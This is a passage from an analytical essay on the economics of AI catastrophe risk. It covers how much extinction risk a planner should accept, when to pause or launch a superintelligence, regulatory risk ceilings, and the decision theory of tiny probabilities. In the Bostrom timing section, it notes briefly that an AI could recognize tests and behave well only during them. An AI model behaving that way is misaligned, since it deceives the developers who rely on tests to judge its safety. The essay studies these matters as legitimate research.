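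At γ = 3, the ceiling on utility is 6.5. Utility starts 0.5 below it, and this shortfall shrinks by 4 percent a year, so it adds up to 0.5/0.06, or about 8.3, out of a possible 325. The cutoff is therefore 1/39, or 2.6 percent. Infinite wealth adds so little because people with this utility curve already get most of the utility that consumption can give them, and ordinary growth would eventually bring them much of the rest.

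Growth of 10 percent a year does nearly as well as a singularity. Jones's cutoffs, in percent, are:

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 57.2 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1. That choice is partly a judgment about which gambles are reckless, much like most people's reaction to Cowen's bet on a second Earth.

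### Why cures count for more than wealth

An AI that could multiply growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves ordinary mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The effective discount rate then falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, and the present value of one unit of utility every year rises from 50 to 66.7. Even if nobody became richer, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 25 percent (1 − 50/66.7). Adding infinite consumption raises this cutoff to only 30.4 percent at γ = 2.

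Extinction and heart disease both take away years of people's lives. The planner values those years in proportion to their number, whereas extra consumption adds less and less utility as consumption rises. Markus' Academy (2023), a summary of a lecture Jones gave in that Princeton series, describes the trade-off as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption". *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to surgery that might kill a patient immediately but would otherwise add many years of life.

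So on Jones's assumptions, the cures that Amodei hopes for are a much stronger argument against forgoing AI than any amount of economic growth. But that argument depends on very large medical gains. If AI lowered mortality by a tenth instead of a half, the longer lives alone would justify an extinction risk of only 5 percent.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk. When Jones lowers the planner's discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the cutoff for infinite consumption without longer lives falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate does, because extinction would destroy an endless future, while the singularity would only speed up the approach to a ceiling on utility.

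With halved mortality, the same change raises both cutoffs to about 91 percent. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner gives great weight to the extra people. He also considers a version where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

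Both results depend on the population growing as people live longer. If limited land or resources kept the population constant, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. A planner who cared only about that total would have no reason to take the risk, but people alive today still would, because they would live longer.

### The shape of the curve

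Jones's cutoff for 10 percent growth varies widely over the range of published averages for γ, so quoting a single cutoff assumes a particular γ. For values not in his table, the same formula gives about 10 percent at γ = 1.5 and 0.3 percent at γ = 7. In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) puts the cutoff at 2 percent or less for γ = 2 or 3, somewhat lower than in the working paper.

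The ceiling is open to doubt because growth brings new goods as well as more of the existing ones. Jones argues in the slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone. That is persuasive about more of the same goods, but a millionaire in 1900 could not have bought penicillin at any price. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling at γ = 2 by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff for infinite consumption would more than double, from 7.1 to 15.6 percent. We can't tell from estimates of γ whether this would happen, because they come from choices among goods that already exist.

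### The value of staying alive

A higher value of life makes any gamble with extinction less attractive. At γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption would be 12.5 percent if a year of life were worth three years' consumption instead of six, and 3.8 percent if it were worth twelve.

Growiec and Prettner's planner values life far more highly when γ is high, so the planner's cutoff for the risk of immediate extinction falls steeply, from 45 percent at γ = 1 to 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2. (Their text gives the figure for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent, but their table shows 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.) Jones's cutoffs also fall as γ rises, but far less steeply, because he keeps today's value of life at 6 for every γ.

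Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to end humanity at a known later date. At γ = 1.5, their planner would accept it if the date were at least 196 years away. Only 42 years would be enough at γ = 1. Discounting explains these results. At 3 percent a year, everything that happens more than 196 years from now has about 0.28 percent of the weight of the whole future, the same as the cutoff for the risk of immediate extinction. Anyone who thinks that people born in two centuries matter as much as people alive today should reject such an AI, whatever their γ.

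When utility has no ceiling, by contrast, a more patient planner accepts a larger immediate risk. At γ = 1 and 30 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept from 34 to 88 percent. The planner still loses the whole future if the gamble fails, but the gains from faster growth keep growing without limit.

### Who gets rich and who takes the risk

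Jones's planner gives everyone the same consumption, but people start from very different levels and would accept different amounts of risk. In his simpler model, with γ = 2 and a hazard of 1 percent, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for more than 11 years and accept a 10.8 percent risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average would never want to switch it on. In the SIEPR article, Jones says that people in poorer countries might therefore tolerate more risk from AI than Americans would, if it greatly improved their living standards.

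Everyone would bear the risk, but AI might enrich only some people. If half the population got infinite consumption and the other half got only ordinary growth, the cutoff at γ = 2 would fall from 7.1 to 3.7 percent. The half with nothing to gain would accept no risk. They could agree to the gamble if the winners shared the proceeds, but they would need a credible promise of sharing before anyone took the risk.

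The people who decide may not resemble the average person either. Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be unusually tolerant of risk. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice for everyone, and think these leaders' careers suggest exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Growiec and Prettner present their results for γ of 1 or less partly to show what such people might choose. In that case, a 45 percent cutoff is a forecast of how much extinction risk those leaders would accept, and it gives the rest of humanity no reason to accept the same risk.

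### When everyone might die together

To Jones's planner, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs. For example, if the end of humanity is twice as bad as the deaths alone, every cutoff in his table is halved.

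Growiec and Prettner suggest that evolution may have made humans more averse to dangers that threaten everyone at once, because people who die can leave children behind, but nobody leaves descendants after extinction. This might explain the feeling, but it doesn't justify it. A better reason for the feeling is that populations can recover. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could restore the old numbers within a few generations, whereas extinction would rule out every later generation. In Jones's formula, a population reduced by a tenth stays a tenth smaller than it would have been, so the formula leaves out this difference.

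Counting lives in proportion to their number also means that the prospect of a very large population can justify a large risk of extinction. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blogger's extension of the paper, lets AI speed up population growth directly. If AI raised growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would be 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in Jones's version with halved mortality. Growth slightly above 2 percent would justify certain extinction, which makes no sense.

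The blogger harsimony therefore tries giving each additional person less value as the population grows. If value rises with the logarithm of population, the cutoff is 36 percent. That figure is unreliable because harsimony sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's world has the same value as extinction.

A curve that flattens more steeply, applied to today's population, gives a cutoff of 8 percent. Extra people add almost no value on that curve, so the cutoff is close to the 7.1 percent that infinite consumption alone would justify at γ = 2. By harsimony's count, the median published estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 25 percent. At that risk, the planner would go ahead in three of the four versions and refuse in this one, so the decision depends on how to value large populations, which data on AI cannot settle.

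As harsimony warns, a society that repeatedly took risks this large would almost certainly destroy itself. A ceiling on utility prevents this if AI brings only more consumption. Each successful gamble moves people closer to the ceiling, so the next one offers less to gain and has a lower cutoff. At γ = 2, a planner who accepted a long series of gambles, each exactly at its cutoff, would run a combined risk of at most 7.1 percent. The combined risk has no such limit if the gains are longer lives or more people, which have no ceiling in Jones's formula.

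All the one-time cutoffs are also based on a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones notes that safety research might lower the risk, in which case it may be better to wait. His cutoffs would then apply only once waiting no longer made AI safer.

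## When to pause and for how long

If safety research can make the launch of an advanced AI less dangerous, deciding how long to pause means choosing when to launch. Each extra year lowers the risk at launch, but meanwhile people keep dying of other causes and go without whatever benefits the AI would have brought them.

### A rule for the launch date

Suppose that launching an advanced AI kills everyone with probability *p*, and that safety research makes *p* fall at a rate *k*. With *k* = 0.25 a year, each year of research removes about 22 percent of the remaining risk. Until the launch, people face a hazard *m* of dying from something else. If we ignore everything they enjoy before the launch, the aim is to maximize their chance of living through both the wait and the launch. For a launch after *t* years, that chance is

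e⁻ᵐᵗ × (1 − *p*₀e⁻ᵏᵗ)

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today. Waiting slightly longer raises the chance in proportion to *kp*, the fall in launch risk. It also lowers the chance in proportion to *m*(1 − *p*), because some people die during the wait who would have survived the launch. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when

*p* = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

If the risk is already below this level, the developer should launch at once.

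Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls at *k* = 0.25. Someone who wants today's people to benefit should set *m* at ordinary mortality, about 2.5 percent a year if people have 40 years left on average. That means launching after about three years, when the risk reaches 9.1 percent. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should instead set *m* at the chance of extinction from other causes. If that is 0.1 percent a year, they should wait about 16 years, until the risk falls to 0.4 percent.

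The best wait also depends on how fast safety research works:

| Rate at which risk falls (*k*) | Wait if *m* is 2.5 percent | Wait if *m* is 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 46 years |
| 0.1 | none | 30 years |
| 0.25 | 3.2 years | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 2.9 years | 9 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 5 years |

When ordinary deaths are counted, both slow and fast research progress shorten the pause. If research is slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves, and if it is fast, the research is soon finished. For people who count only extinction, a much longer pause is worthwhile, even when research is slow.

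The two groups would lose very different amounts by using each other's launch dates. At *k* = 0.25, an average of 80 percent of today's people would live to benefit from an immediate launch, 84 percent from a launch after three years and 67 percent from one after 16 years. Humanity's chance of survival would be 80 percent with an immediate launch, 91 percent after three years and 98 percent after 16. Much of the disagreement about long pauses is therefore about whose survival counts, and better estimates of the risk would not settle that part.

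### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom looks for the launch date that is best for people alive today. He compares AI to risky surgery, for which a patient might do well to wait for a more skillful surgeon. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people die every day without AI.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence at once or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit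 would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure doesn't show that people should take such a risk when they could wait. Bostrom's timing model also counts the years people live before the launch, which changes the rule slightly:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Here *m*₀ is annual mortality before the launch and *m*₁ is annual mortality after a successful one. Setting *k* to zero, so that waiting doesn't reduce the risk, gives 97 percent again. But if the risk starts at 97 percent and falls at *k* = 0.25, people should wait nearly ten years and launch when it reaches 8.8 percent. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,000 years, compared with 42 if they launched at once.

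Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The dates below come from applying his formulas to the earlier example, in which the risk starts at 20 percent. They are illustrative calculations, not results he reported. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None (only length of life counts) | 3.3 years | 8.8 percent |
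| Future years discounted at 3 percent a year | 3.7 years | 8.0 percent |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 1.7 years | 13 percent |
| Risk aversion over life-years, γ = 0.26 | 2.7 years | 10 percent |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the extra centuries of life lie far in the future. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but even if that life were infinitely good, people in this example should wait until the risk fell to 18 percent, because dying in the launch would deprive them of it.

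Risk aversion changes the date by only about a year. The γ here measures how quickly the value of extra years falls as a life gets longer, so it differs from the γ for consumption. Bostrom takes 0.26 from health research on how people value lives of different lengths, and considers a range from 0.15 to 0.35. Someone with γ = 0.26 would refuse an even chance of doubling their remaining years or dying at once. They would accept the gamble if the chance of death were below 40 percent, though many people would surely refuse it at just under 40 percent.

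The finding that risk aversion matters little therefore holds only if risk aversion is weak. In the choice between launching now and never launching, γ = 0.26 lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to 93 percent, but γ = 0.9 would lower it to 30 percent. The health research also concerns lives of ordinary length, so it is weak evidence about how people would value their thousandth year of life.

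### Pausing once the system exists

So far we have assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow later, as they run out of easier problems.

Suppose that the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, and that it falls at *k* = 2 for three months, at 0.5 for the next year and at 0.05 after that. By the simple rule, someone who counts ordinary mortality should launch after 15 months, at a risk of 7.4 percent, because progress then becomes too slow to justify the deaths that occur during a longer wait. Bostrom similarly advises moving quickly until the system exists, then being ready to pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. In many of his scenarios, even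 speeding up the earlier work is worthwhile. But someone who counted only a 0.1 percent extinction hazard would wait nearly 28 years in the example above, so fast early progress alone doesn't justify a short pause.

Fixing a launch date in advance also prevents developers from acting on what they learn along the way. In another of Bostrom's models, the system's initial risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and developers test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 percent of the time. The average risk starts at 50 percent. Leaving aside the progress between tests, one pass lowers it to about 20 percent and one failure raises it to about 80 percent. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps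 failing.

Testing works only if dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. An AI that recognized tests and behaved well during them could pass every time, and developers would grow more confident without good reason. Developers must also be willing to delay a launch when a test goes badly, which Bostrom considers crucial.

The best date also differs from person to person. In the first example, with risk falling at *k* = 0.25, someone with a 6 percent annual chance of dying should want the launch within about two months. Healthy young people can wait much longer. Bostrom argues that the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should choose an earlier date. This argument assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits.

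Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to accept a later one. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, capabilities could jump when it ends. A pause meant to be temporary could also become a permanent ban. He thinks a leading developer that delays its own launch faces fewer of these dangers, because its pause ends when a rival catches up. But he sees leads of only a few months.

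### Objections to Bostrom's analysis

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom, whose earlier work gave great weight to future generations, counts only people alive today. Even modest concern for later generations changes the best launch date a great deal. In the example where risk falls steadily from 20 percent, the best time to launch for people alive today is after 3.3 years, at a risk of 8.8 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 11 years and launch at a risk of 1.3 percent.

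Häggström also complains that the analysis is based on people's well-being rather than on what they want. He expects most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, and neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey of public opinion. Häggström would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom never discusses consent. He also fears that policymakers will remember the bold conclusion without the narrow assumptions behind it.

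In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he wouldn't defend concern for existing people as the whole of ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately. He also observes that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The paper states that its models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

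These replies justify studying a narrow question, but they don't make its answer a good guide to policy. Anyone who gives some weight to future people should choose a later date than the one Bostrom's models give. Government spending doesn't settle how much weight future people deserve, and a government that neglects them in its budget might still refuse to put their existence at risk.

Other critics object that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97 percent chance of extinction like a plan to kill 97 percent of people by lottery so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan horrifying, and extinction would be even worse for future generations. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He added that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal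 lives, which some people consider bad in itself. Both points count against the lottery, but neither makes the gamble with extinction more attractive.

People may also be able to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that better anti-aging medicine would justify a longer wait. If a treatment cut mortality by 90 percent, to 0.25 percent a year, the simple rule would extend the wait in the first example from three years to 12. His paper considers such breakthroughs but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and some critics think this omission biases the analysis toward an early launch.

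### What waiting can teach

Delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a technology any safer, because people may learn whether to use it. Courbage and colleagues illustrate this with a project that nobody can stop once it has begun. It brings an immediate benefit of 1, followed by a gain or loss of 3 with equal probability. Its expected value is 1, so a plain cost-benefit test favors starting now. But if waiting lets people find out whether the later result will be good or bad, they can give up the immediate benefit and start only if the news is good, which raises the expected value to 1.5.

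Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this advantage of keeping a choice open in 1974, and economists call it option value. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the people in the example care only about the average result. Waiting helps them only if they learn something reliable from it. If they learned nothing, they would lose the immediate benefit for no gain. Research that was sometimes wrong would have to be right more than five times in six to justify the wait.

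The prospect of learning more doesn't always justify more caution now. Courbage and colleagues describe a model that Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich published in 2000, in which today's consumption adds to a pollutant whose harm is uncertain. Expecting to know more later gives people a reason to keep their options open, but it also lets them count on adjusting their behavior later. With the standard utility function, better future information makes people consume less today only if γ is below 1. Most published averages for γ are 1 or higher, so in this model the prospect of better information would often justify less caution. An AI that might kill everyone is closer to the irreversible project than to this model, because people can respond to pollution by consuming less later but can't adjust after extinction.

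Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) and Joshua Gans (2025) study how society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms. Pausing is useful if laboratory research can reveal the harms. But if they show up only in practice, people need to use the technology to learn about them, ideally on a scale small enough that they can recover from mistakes.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning. People learn about a technology by advancing it, which can't be undone, and by waiting, which delays its benefits. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if the evidence is bad. The regulator in their model doesn't know how a company learns or what it wants, and its best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the technology may advance and changes as evidence comes in. A single long halt would give up what people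 could learn by advancing carefully.

Koh and Sanguanmoo agree with Amodei that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments came too early. They argue that stronger models have since caused no significant harm and that people have learned a great deal from them. But the absence of harm so far is weak evidence that a pause would have been a mistake, because an unwise gamble can still turn out well and people who feared extinction were mostly worried about much more capable systems.

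### Risk per month and risk per step

A slower pace can raise or lower the total risk, depending on what causes the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) separates the risk of living with a technology from the risk of developing the next one. The risk of living with a technology builds up over time. If the current level of technology carries a 1 percent annual hazard, the total risk of staying there is 4.9 percent over five years and 9.5 percent over ten. If society will move on to something safer, it should therefore do so quickly.

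Each step in developing something new carries risk. Ten new models that each carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe bring a total risk of 9.6 percent, whether developers build them in one year or in ten. Slowing down therefore only delays a possible catastrophe, unless developers use the time to make each step safer. Stopping for good would avoid the risk from the remaining steps.

Moving faster can make a step more dangerous, for example if developers rush their tests. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, slowing down lowers the total risk if doubling the pace more than doubles the hazard per month, but raises it if the hazard less than doubles, and nobody knows which is true of AI.

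Even so, Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. As people get richer, they should be willing to spend more on safety, for the same reasons that Jones's planner becomes more cautious. If γ is above 1, that spending can eventually lower the hazard faster than new technology raises it. In their main numerical example, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-term survival modestly, by 0.7 percentage points from about 65 percent.

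That argument applies only partly to a pause in AI development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a change in the pace of all technology, whereas a pause could hold back dangerous AI models while research on safety and vaccines continues. They also assume that governments spend the right amount on safety. They acknowledge that bad policy could overturn their result, and cite Shulman and Thornley's view that governments spend far too little.

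### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Governments may want to promise both that the danger will stay below some level and that no rival will overtake their companies. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates when a regulator can keep both promises. His numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project's example, in which 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

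In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its AI's capabilities, and researching safety. Running the current model and building a stronger one are both dangerous, but safety knowledge reduces the danger of each. The regulator limits the total hazard to about 5 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also requires every advance to arrive no more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

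Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers have to halve the hazard nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at the normal pace plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can stay within both the permitted hazard and the permitted delay.

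Gan then describes a plan that works if the research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. For a year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. It then carries out the development it would have done at full speed, one year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, this development takes an eighth of that power instead of half. The company can put the rest into safety research or use some of it to serve customers.

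| Plan | Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 percent | 75 percent | none |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 69 percent | 8 percent | 13 percent |
| The same plan | 100 percent | 2 percent | 13 percent |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40 percent of computing power for safety | 100 percent | 8 percent | 4.1 percent |

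Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent would mean giving up 13 percent of services over five years, and customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The total loss is small only because computing power doubles every six months, so most of the services come in the later years. Gan assumes that computing power grows at that rate whatever the company does, but a real company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for new chips.

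The greatest uncertainty is how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He chose that figure to match the AI Futures Project's guess about how far careful pacing could lower the risk. If the research were half as productive, a company that slowed down just enough to obey the limit on risk would finish 25 months late instead of 12, and if it were a quarter as productive, 52 months late. With better evidence on productivity, a regulator would therefore know which promises it could keep.

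The monthly limit alone does not keep the total risk low. A hazard of just under 5 percent a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The total risk under Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard stays far below the limit most of the time. A regulator that wants to cap the total risk should set a limit for the whole period.

### Early or late?

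Gan's results favor pausing early, while Bostrom would wait until a system is ready to launch. In Gan's model, an extra month of pause is worthwhile if the month's research removes more later hazard than running the current model for that month creates. Early on, the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger comes later. A 12-month pause at the start that moves research computing power to safety lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. By month 16 of development at full speed, an extra month of ordinary safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer.

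Gan's answer changes if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge becomes outdated. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time for the 12-month pause is after about nine months. But pausing then instead of at the start lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about a finished but unreleased system. In his main models, Bostrom assumes AI is harmless until launch, while Gan assumes a powerful system is dangerous whenever anyone runs it. A developer that pauses late therefore has to control the system tightly. If it keeps using the system throughout the company, delaying the public release may add little safety.

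If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger. In Gan's scenario, requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer with each dangerous model. Making companies use older models in their own research would raise it by 16.8 points.

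A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody learned anything. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so companies would later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that doubling the pace doubles the hazard from building new models. If it more than doubles the hazard, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

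## Very small and very uncertain probabilities

The calculations so far assumed a known chance of catastrophe. Published estimates for AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and some people think the chance is too small to measure. Expected-utility theory handles conflicting estimates by averaging them. Tiny probabilities are harder to handle, because if the possible loss has no limit, even a negligible chance of a large enough loss can outweigh everything else.

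### Averaging conflicting estimates

Suppose a developer thinks the risk of catastrophe from releasing a model is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. In expected-utility theory, this counts as a risk of 5.05 percent, the average of the two, because averaging the expected utilities for the two risks gives the same result as calculating once with the average risk. For a single decision, the developer should therefore choose as if sure that the risk is 5.05 percent.

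High estimates dominate such averages. Someone might be 90 percent sure that the risk is one in a million, but allow a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent, the median answer in Katja Grace's survey. Their average is about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times their favored estimate. To get the average down to 1 in 100,000, they would have to give the 5 percent figure less than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right. Few people could justify that much confidence on a question with so little evidence.

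The spread between estimates matters if the developer can learn more before deciding, because waiting then has option value. A study that showed which estimate was right could change the decision of a developer torn between them, but it would not help one who already knew that the risk was 5.05 percent.

The spread also matters when people face the same risk repeatedly. If the annual risk is known to be 5.05 percent, the chance of surviving ten years is 60 percent. If the annual risk stays the same every year but is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the chance is 67 percent, because each year without a catastrophe makes the lower figure more likely.

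### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when nobody knows how bad a catastrophe could get. He called his main result the dismal theorem. His example was global warming, but the theorem applies to any danger that meets its conditions.

Weitzman assumes that shocks to future consumption follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) of unknown width. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, few or none of them of disasters, so they can't rule out that it is very large. If the width were known, extreme losses would be vanishingly rare. Averaging over all the possible widths instead produces a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of a shock falls only as a power of its size. More data makes the tail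 thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

He then assumes that losses could reduce consumption to zero and that people have the standard utility function with constant γ. An extra unit of consumption is then worth *c*⁻ᵞ, which grows without limit as *c* approaches zero. With a fat tail, this value rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and society should be willing to give up nearly all its income to make the future slightly safer.

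Weitzman did not recommend doing that. He concluded that, in practice, analysts can't safely ignore the far end of the distribution. He roughly estimated that a doubling of greenhouse gases had a 5 percent chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these numbers wildly uncertain, and argued that the less people know about such probabilities, the more seriously they should take them.

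### Putting a limit on the loss

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected to the assumption about utility. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus found this unrealistic and proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

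MIT economist Robert Pindyck shows the effect of such a limit in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010). In his simple model, warming of *T*°C leaves people with 1/(1 + *T*) of their consumption, so they lose 91 percent of it at 10°C. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of 20°C or more is 0.0045 percent with the thin tail and 1.7 percent with the fat one.

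With the fat tail, consumption is about 2.5 times less likely to fall below a quarter of today's level than below half of it, and each further halving lowers the probability by the same factor. But if γ is 2, each halving also makes an extra unit of consumption four times as valuable, so the expected value of an extra unit grows without limit as larger losses are included. Pindyck therefore assumes that the value of an extra unit stops rising once losses reach some level. The table applies his formulas to several illustrative levels, with an extra unit worth 1 if there is no warming.

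| Loss at which the value stops rising | Expected value of an extra unit, thin tail | Expected value of an extra unit, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 86 percent of consumption | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 91 percent | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 99 percent | 13 | 63 |
| 99.9 percent | 13 | 298 |
| It never stops | 13 | infinite |

Any limit removes the infinity, and a low one can make the case for action stronger with the thin tail than with the fat one. But with the fat tail, the answer depends heavily on where the limit lies. Weitzman had anticipated this and put a floor under consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life but for civilization as a whole. If γ is 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption when survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1 percent when it is worth 1,000 times as much as a year's consumption. Nobody knows the right value, so replacing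 infinity with a large number leaves much of the problem unsolved.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes shouldn't affect the choice of policy, however much they add to the expected loss. The same is true of AI disasters that no pause could make less likely.

For the people alive today, extinction is a loss of limited size. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 per person. The dismal theorem therefore gives no reason to spend without limit on AI precautions, but the stakes can grow without limit if they include everyone who might live in the future.

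### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom told a story about unlimited stakes. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him something far more valuable the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value once the reward is worth more than a quadrillion times as much as the wallet.

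Some arguments for AI precautions look similar. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people will live in the future if humanity survives, which is 10 billion people per century for 100 million years. A precaution that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average. At $10 million a life, it would be worth $100 trillion, more than three years of American GDP. If we assume more future people, an even smaller cut in the risk could justify the same spending.

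Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, precisely defines fanaticism, the view behind such arguments. It holds that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is a finite prize so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the sure benefit. His main example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly save a life by distributing bed nets against malaria. The other does research that has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. An expected-value maximizer who counts every life equally has to give the money to the research.

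Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. He then offers 100 years with a probability of about 99.8 percent, and continues to multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person will almost certainly die that night.

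One way to avoid this result is to refuse one of the exchanges, and so turn down an enormous gain to avoid a very small extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they call accepting every exchange recklessness. The only other way is to give up transitivity and deny that the last ticket is better than the first.

### The price of each way out

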